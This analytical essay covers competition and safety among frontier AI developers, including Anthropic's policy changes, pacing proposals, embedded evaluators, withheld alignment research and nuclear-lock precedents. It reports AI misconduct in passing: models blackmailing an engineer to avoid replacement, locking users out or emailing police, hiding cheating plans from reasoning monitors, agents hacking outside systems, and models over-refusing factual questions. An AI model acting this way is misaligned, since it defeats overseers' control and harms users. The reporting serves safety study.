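The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up its promise because of a race it expected, so the change is weak evidence that any rival had already forced it to cut safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's blunter explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors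 are blazing ahead".

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every relevant competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
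| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, which is where the formal models predict the most pressure to skimp on safety. For cases the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

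The first row closely fits Armstrong and colleagues' game, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The promise in the second row could help developers cooperate. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and a public promise to match a careful rival makes holding back less risky for that rival. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough, and admits that it often won't have the information to tell.

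Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any existing protection. In the thezvi blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He also praises the company for breaking the promise openly instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release.

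Anthropic's explanation is useful evidence, even though blaming competitors is a convenient way for a company to get out of an expensive promise. A company whose reputation depends on safety had little to gain by announcing that it could no longer promise to stop.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this should work. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented staff, and detailed accounts of risk help the public judge the industry.

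The most specific mechanism is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. In the payoff table for developers A and B, this would reward testing and offset some of the safety tax.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a weakness in this evidence, which is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whichever practice the company likes to hear about. Other employers would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

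Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. The timing fits a race to the top, but the British government was asking developers to publish safety policies in the same period. By February 2026, all three companies also had similar escape clauses, which made some of their protections depend on what rivals did.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages both a race towards safer practices and a race towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the safest available practices are inadequate.

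Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, makes a different objection in a letter to former colleagues. The letter's main point, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, is that Anthropic can't easily set an example for rivals it has "alienated". Zarkesh argues that developers need communication, trust and shared standards, and criticises Amodei for referring to a major OpenAI safety disclosure in a way Zarkesh considers dismissive. Zarkesh also warns that combining frontier research with too much hostility towards competitors could in some circumstances make the whole field less safe.

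Zarkesh criticizes Anthropic but credits it with useful research and with attracting people motivated by altruism. The argument is based on one person's experience and on conversations after leaving, which also made Zarkesh think better of Sam Altman.

The argument seems strongest for cooperation that requires people to confide in each other. A developer can copy a published safety policy from a company it dislikes, but it is less likely to tell that company about a flaw in its own safeguards or to believe the company's private assurance that it has slowed down. Distrust already affects what Anthropic sells. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it feared helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

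### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei calls for companies to improve AI more slowly. He had earlier argued that slowing the technology substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wants companies to act now because AI began to speed up its own development in roughly the summer, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

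He also argues that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thinks the old objection that researchers wouldn't know what to do with the time was right in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter.

The plan has three steps. In the first, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei expects they will need government help to do this. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

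In September, Anthropic committed only to the step that doesn't slow development. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI, but no such limit had been set yet.

The November essay goes further by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei also announced voluntary steps towards these principles, and Anthropic is postponing its next large training run by at least six weeks, though no rival has to do the same. The delay may not be very expensive, since the investment firm Wedbush expects the essay to have no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to EconoTimes.

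Gan's model roughly estimates how much more a shared limit could achieve than one developer acting alone. If one of three racing developers cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three do, it falls to 52%. A common rule limited to delaying the end of takeoff by a year or less lowers it to 47% at best. These figures depend on all the assumptions behind the 75%, but they suggest why Amodei wants rivals and governments involved, and that a one-year delay might leave much of the danger in place.

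Amodei says that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". Because he heads a leading developer, his statement supports the claim that competition weakens safety, but it also supports the laws he is asking for and flatters Anthropic as the company trying to resist. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him about the incentives but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay" the share sale. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

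### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, soon after the September essay appeared, Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. This is probably the best recent example of one company following another's lead on safety, and it happened despite the bad relations Zarkesh describes. OpenAI also had its own reasons, since its agents had caused the Hugging Face incident.

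Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access on different terms. Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access, which it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. In June, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings.

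Embedded evaluators could expose the hidden progress that undermines a pact in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they report on how fast a company is progressing as well as on safety, and if rivals hear about a breach quickly. If the company has the right to delay publication, rivals could lose much of the time an early warning was meant to save.

Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, and throwing METR out might hurt the company, but no American regulator will fine Anthropic because METR disapproves of a training run.

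The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The family connection is indirect and proves nothing about METR's judgement, but the contract gives Accenture a more obvious reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

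### The White House accord

On September 29, Donald Trump and leading executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth is the chip maker Nvidia. The accord has four layers, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

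1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. So each company can choose its own examiner and decide what to examine. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

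The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race. Turning the four layers into law would still leave each developer free to choose its pace. Gan adds that a voluntary promise to slow down would also fail, because at the pace that is best for all the developers together, each one could gain by speeding up. A pledge would hold only if something other than goodwill kept the companies to it.

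Gan's model can't measure how well the audits would work. An auditor that catches one agent attacking outside computers might prevent a disaster at any speed. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so outsiders may not learn whether the auditors find anything.

Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, an internal team like the one in the second layer would need the power to overrule executives, but the agreement requires only that companies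 "empower" it.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids some cooperation between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output. Courts treat a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit production, as illegal in itself, and the law firm doubts that any safety argument would change that. When the restriction belongs to a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its benefits against its harm to competition.

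Developers therefore face more risk if they promise to "collectively slow capability development" than if they fund safety research together and each set their own timetable. Unfortunately, only a promise to slow down together would change the incentive to race.

Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Lehane meant exchanging safety information and Amodei meant limiting speed. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes Amodei as asking for permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

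Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It would remove one excuse for keeping safety findings from competitors, but it wouldn't allow companies to agree to limit their pace. A developer that simply publishes an alignment technique makes no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is a poor explanation for keeping such a technique secret.

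In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Gan is more sympathetic and would distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers, so people would get more use of existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model doesn't include prices, and Gan doesn't claim that customers would be better off or that an exemption would be harmless.

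A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. But it would need a government that wanted to slow AI down.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump refuses to slow AI development. Alberto quotes his reason: "whoever wins AI wins." Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", Claims Journal reports. His administration had taken this view from the start. Its 2025 action plan, quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described "a race to achieve global dominance".

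The administration's actions have been less consistent than its language. It held up the wider release of GPT-5.6 this summer, and in June Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days to review powerful models before their release. A draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing the stricter version after objections from the industry, including from Sacks. This is fairly direct evidence that a wish for faster releases shortened a safety review, although the executives who now ask for pacing may not have been among those who objected.

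Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which also criticized Amodei's proposal, calling it an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but Amodei's plan gives the charge some support. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on exports to China, and he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow Chinese companies much more than American ones.

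Each government can point to the other's refusal as a reason to continue, but they have managed more modest cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow either country, but one could use it to warn the other about a failure that the other's developers might be about to repeat.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

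A company that is ahead has reason to like a rule that keeps everyone in their present positions. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, since only large, established companies could afford to comply, and suggests that open models may be the competitors Anthropic fears most. Karpf sees the same conflict of interest but concludes that somebody should restrain AI companies, and that the companies themselves shouldn't decide how.

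Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. Their support is hard to explain if pacing would only protect Anthropic's lead, because its closest competitors would be giving up their chance to overtake it. It makes more sense if they also fear a disaster, or if all these companies would benefit from keeping newcomers out. Neither the endorsements nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can be used to tell these motives apart.

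The details of a law would reveal more than the endorsements do. A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first. A low threshold would also cover smaller companies, and EconoTimes reports that Sacks has criticised a proposed cutoff at about a hundredth of the computing power behind leading models. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to regulators and lawsuits, which suggests that protecting its business is not its only aim.

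## What is known about alignment research that stays unpublished

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish an alignment technique. That decision matters more as safety research moves from universities into AI companies, a shift that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. No company lists the results it withholds, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, staff remarks and occasional company admissions.

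The fullest account is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay whose author searched public sources and questioned current and former employees. The author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. He or she thinks ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of it. The essay doesn't estimate how much research is unpublished. Its evidence is strongest for Google DeepMind, where a newspaper had already interviewed several scientists.

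### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies and remained committed to publishing (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

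The embargo probably affects capability research more than alignment research, because DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting. Delaying a paper on faster training doesn't make a rival's model less safe. But former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. This is deliberate withholding of safety findings, though a comparison of two models is less useful to a rival than a method for fixing an unsafe one.

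Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The company feared that publishing such work would seem hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives affected companies a chance to fix the flaws before publication. If DeepMind warned OpenAI privately, secrecy did little harm in that case and may have kept the flaw from attackers.

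A six-month embargo is longer than the recent gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones, so a rival could train and release its next model before it could read an embargoed paper. If that paper contained a safety technique, the delay would affect that model much as permanent secrecy would.

DeepMind may also have lost staff because of its new rules. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers, found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but staff also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 21% went to Meta, so the wish to publish probably doesn't explain all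 the departures.

### What OpenAI's staff say

The best-known claim about OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". He was an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo's *A top engineer reveals OpenAI’s culture of secrets and chaos*. He worked on a coding product and was not a safety researcher. He was writing mostly about practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons.

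Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, but that there isn't much of it. Gao and French-Owen could both be right, since French-Owen may have been thinking of filters and monitoring systems that Gao wouldn't count as research on existential risk. Many of these would still help another developer make its model safer.

Gao had never met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, had met it "in a few different projects and contexts". Gao then conceded that colleagues had probably been blocked in a number of cases, and described being unusually willing to ignore the company's incentives. Their accounts are the strongest evidence that OpenAI has deliberately discouraged publication of some work on catastrophic risk, because both people are named and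 Adler experienced it directly. But neither identified a paper, so nobody can judge how useful the unpublished work would have been.

*On closed-door AI safety research* cites an anonymous former policy researcher who said that OpenAI had made it harder over the years to get approval to publish, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. A later dispute about economic research fits this account. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a Wired report that at least two members of OpenAI's economics team quit, partly because they felt the company was reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects.

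A preference for solutions would be especially harmful in alignment research, where a problem may take years to solve. A researcher who finds that a popular test misses a certain kind of deception has no solution to offer, but every developer using the test would benefit from knowing.

Another former OpenAI employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, had mostly been free to publish, and that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. Breakthroughs that spread this way could help companies in the same city but are less likely to reach a developer in China.

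### What Anthropic keeps back

A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025 another senior researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The two accounts agree, but both come from unnamed people describing their own employer.

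Anthropic has since acknowledged, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that it can't share all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. This is better evidence than an anonymous remark because the company itself admits to a commercial motive. But information about training could mean the size of a training run or a method that stops a model from deceiving users, and only the second would be a withheld alignment technique.

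Anthropic's alternative to full publication is to let outside evaluators see confidential material and report their conclusions. The terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. Two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it only redacts confidential information.

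Anthropic settled on three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started, need the company's approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels don't, and can publicly challenge redactions. METR has the highest level, but its staff still can't see the model's architecture.

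Under this arrangement, the public can learn how dangerous a model is without rivals learning how to make theirs safer. If Anthropic had an unusual way of training a model to admit its mistakes, evaluators would need to understand the method to judge whether the admissions were reliable, but Anthropic might consider it a trade secret and redact it. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but close one of the informal routes by which safety knowledge spreads.

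### Lack of time or deliberate secrecy

Alignment research can go unpublished without any plan to keep it from rivals. A safety team may finish an experiment, use the result in the next model and never write it up. Much of its work is small engineering improvements that no conference would accept. Gao said that OpenAI rewards people more for putting a safeguard into a product than for writing a paper about it.

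The evidence that companies deliberately withhold research, through embargoes or managers' refusals, is fairly good for DeepMind and moderate for OpenAI. For Anthropic, there is a general admission but no public example of a suppressed alignment paper. At all three companies, the best-supported reports concern findings that would embarrass the company or reveal commercial secrets. No public source identifies a specific, effective alignment technique that a frontier developer has kept from its rivals to gain an advantage.

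That absence is only weakly reassuring, because a well-kept secret would leave no public trace. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a company might even hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. In the example with developers A and B, A used the technique it withheld to make its own model safer, but if A hides the technique without using it, both models remain dangerous.

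Rivals can't learn from a result that a company keeps secret or that its researchers have no time to write up, but the remedies differ. A company can fix a lack of time by letting researchers post short notes about early results, but that won't help if executives object to the results themselves. The two causes can overlap, because a company in a race may choose to leave its safety staff no time for writing.

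### MIRI's secret research

Commercial rivalry doesn't explain all unpublished alignment research. In 2018 MIRI, a nonprofit with no AI product to sell, decided to keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly chose to release them, which they would usually do only if they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered research that MIRI hoped would replace confused ideas about alignment with precise ones.

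MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explains that such research can affect capabilities in unpredictable ways, using two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a computer's calculations but doesn't make them faster, so an alignment idea like this would be safe to publish. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning, which nobody could have foreseen at the start. MIRI did not know which of these its own ideas would resemble.

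MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some lines of thought because these might help advance AI capabilities. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they knew that nothing they said would be shared. MIRI therefore expected secrecy to speed up its work, but also to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money, get criticism and help researchers elsewhere. It called these drawbacks "substantial".

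For the first year, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported steady research and growing success in recruitment, but outsiders could not check the research. In December 2020, MIRI announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. By the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute was turning from technical research to policy and outreach.

MIRI's programme might have failed even if it had been public, since most ambitious research fails. Frontier developers might have had little use for its results anyway, because MIRI was trying to find new foundations for AI that didn't depend on today's machine-learning methods. The clearest loss from the secrecy is that other researchers can't learn much from what MIRI tried.

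MIRI also conceded in 2018 that secrecy would matter less if existing deep-learning methods were already close to AGI. Its ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities, and would be valuable mostly through direct use in deep-learning systems. AI has since advanced quickly through deep learning, which weakened the case for secrecy by MIRI's own reasoning, although it doesn't show that publishing would have helped.

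### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs, is the best-known alignment method to become a commercial success. Paul Christiano began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones. The team published its first results that year and applied the method to language models by 2019. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

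In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends this work, arguing that researchers have to build a simple alignment method before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods need many of the same components. He expected others to develop RLHF once it became commercially important. His "wild" guess is that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models, brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

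Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He doubted that others would have done the work anyway, noting that the only other capabilities-focused company to have built its own RLHF system by then was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

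Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and much better than the public expected. He thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed these models' capabilities by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The two then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share would be smaller. They all rest on rough assumptions about investment and its effects.

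In February, Bing's hostile chatbot gave Habryka and Christiano something closer to a test. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

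This argument is mostly about whether OpenAI should have developed RLHF rather than whether it should have published it. If OpenAI had kept the method secret, it could still have used it in ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders would have known about it from their time at OpenAI, and DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper. Secrecy would mainly have slowed companies without such connections. The case therefore shows that alignment research can speed up commercial AI, but it is much weaker evidence that publication caused the speed-up.

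### Whether rivals use published methods

By 2023 the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using RLHF for GPT-4, Claude and Bard. But RLHF made their chatbots more useful, so its spread doesn't show that a company would adopt a method that only made its model safer.

A second example has the same problem. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, so that training needs fewer human judgements. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its DeepSeek-V3 technical paper that it had used this approach. Publication clearly spread the method to a competitor in another country. However, DeepSeek emphasised that the method improved the model's scores on subjective questions, which have no single correct answer, so it may have used the method more for quality than for safety.

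Interpretability is an example with less obvious commercial value. In October 2023 Anthropic published research on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features. Academics had published similar work shortly before. Within a year, OpenAI had applied the technique to GPT-4, and DeepMind had released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open models. In March 2025 a DeepMind team reported that the technique had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and that they were giving it lower priority. Other developers could use that result to avoid wasting time.

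Sparse autoencoders are research tools, and a company can adopt one without delaying a release or giving up a profitable feature. It is much harder to find evidence that a rival copied an expensive safeguard solely because another company had published it. Companies seldom credit competitors for their safeguards, so there may be cases that outsiders can't see. Still, the assumption that rivals would use a shared technique is well supported for cheap or profitable methods and mostly unproven for expensive ones.

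### Joint papers and shared tests

Competitors have also worked together on findings that would be hard for any company to sell. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When it penalised a model for planning to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. A former OpenAI researcher said people at the company had suspected this would happen since 2023. The evidence was published about two years later, but testing the idea also required models that could reason well enough.

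In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper arguing that reading a model's reasoning is a useful but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. They urged developers to consider how their training choices affect how well it works. This warning is close to the ideal case for sharing, because it reveals little about how to build a more capable model and a rival can act on it with fairly little effort. Acting on it may still put a developer at a disadvantage if a less readable way of reasoning turns out to be faster.

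That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. As competitors, each had reason to look for faults. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer many factual questions when unsure, which reduced errors but made the models less useful.

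The companies exchanged test results rather than training methods, and they tested models already on the market. Earlier in August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Companies can apparently keep cooperating in this way during a commercial dispute, at least when they don't have to reveal much.

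The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is meant to make sharing more regular. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement the Forum had drafted on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the public description doesn't mention sharing solutions, such as alignment techniques. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. A company could keep to the published terms by warning its rivals that models have learned to evade a certain monitor, without sharing its fix.

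### The cost of candour

A developer that reports its model's faults may get worse publicity than one that never looked for them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, where users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged bold action, it sometimes locked the users out of systems or emailed the press and the police.

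Many news stories treated these results as a scandal about Claude. Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising the reports to the police as a feature, although the system card described them as a cause for concern. Anthropic took most of the blame, but a month later it published a similar blackmail test of 16 models from several developers, which found the same fault in its competitors' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

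The bad press doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much, since its popularity with companies grew during the rest of the year. But Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so some customers may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty. A company without that reputation could expect less credit for a similar report. DeepMind's reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons and the resistance Adler met at OpenAI suggest that other developers worry about embarrassment, even if they overestimate the harm it would do them.

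## Precedents from nuclear weapons, cars and aviation

The record of when safety knowledge was shared or withheld is fuller for nuclear weapons, cars and aviation than for AI, because governments have declassified papers and investigators have obtained companies' internal messages. The best-known cases are a biased sample, since people remember those where sharing saved lives or secrecy led to deaths and forget those with less dramatic results.

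### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) writes that PALs guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the United States originally wanted them because of its own allies. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft and missiles.

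In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those in American hands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had described the equipment a week earlier. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Where this lock didn't fit, a simple combination lock would cover the socket for the bomb's arming plug.

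Wiesner expected the locks to stop a deranged person and to deter troops from using a weapon without orders during a crisis. He didn't think they could fully protect a stolen weapon, because the thieves could try to bypass the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

The safety tax here was the chance that a weapon would fail when a commander needed it. Wiesner thought the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. If necessary, headquarters could also give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness but remove most of the protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the Air Force had kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told the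 US Senate that people matter most, followed by the rules for using such hardware, and then the hardware itself.

### What the United States told its rivals

An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, explained the idea and purpose of the American locks, but not their design, in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan.

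The Soviet Union later put coded locks on many of its weapons. It is hard to attribute this to the speech, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep officers from acting alone. But the United States gave up very little by sharing the idea, so even a small chance of influencing Soviet practice made it worthwhile.

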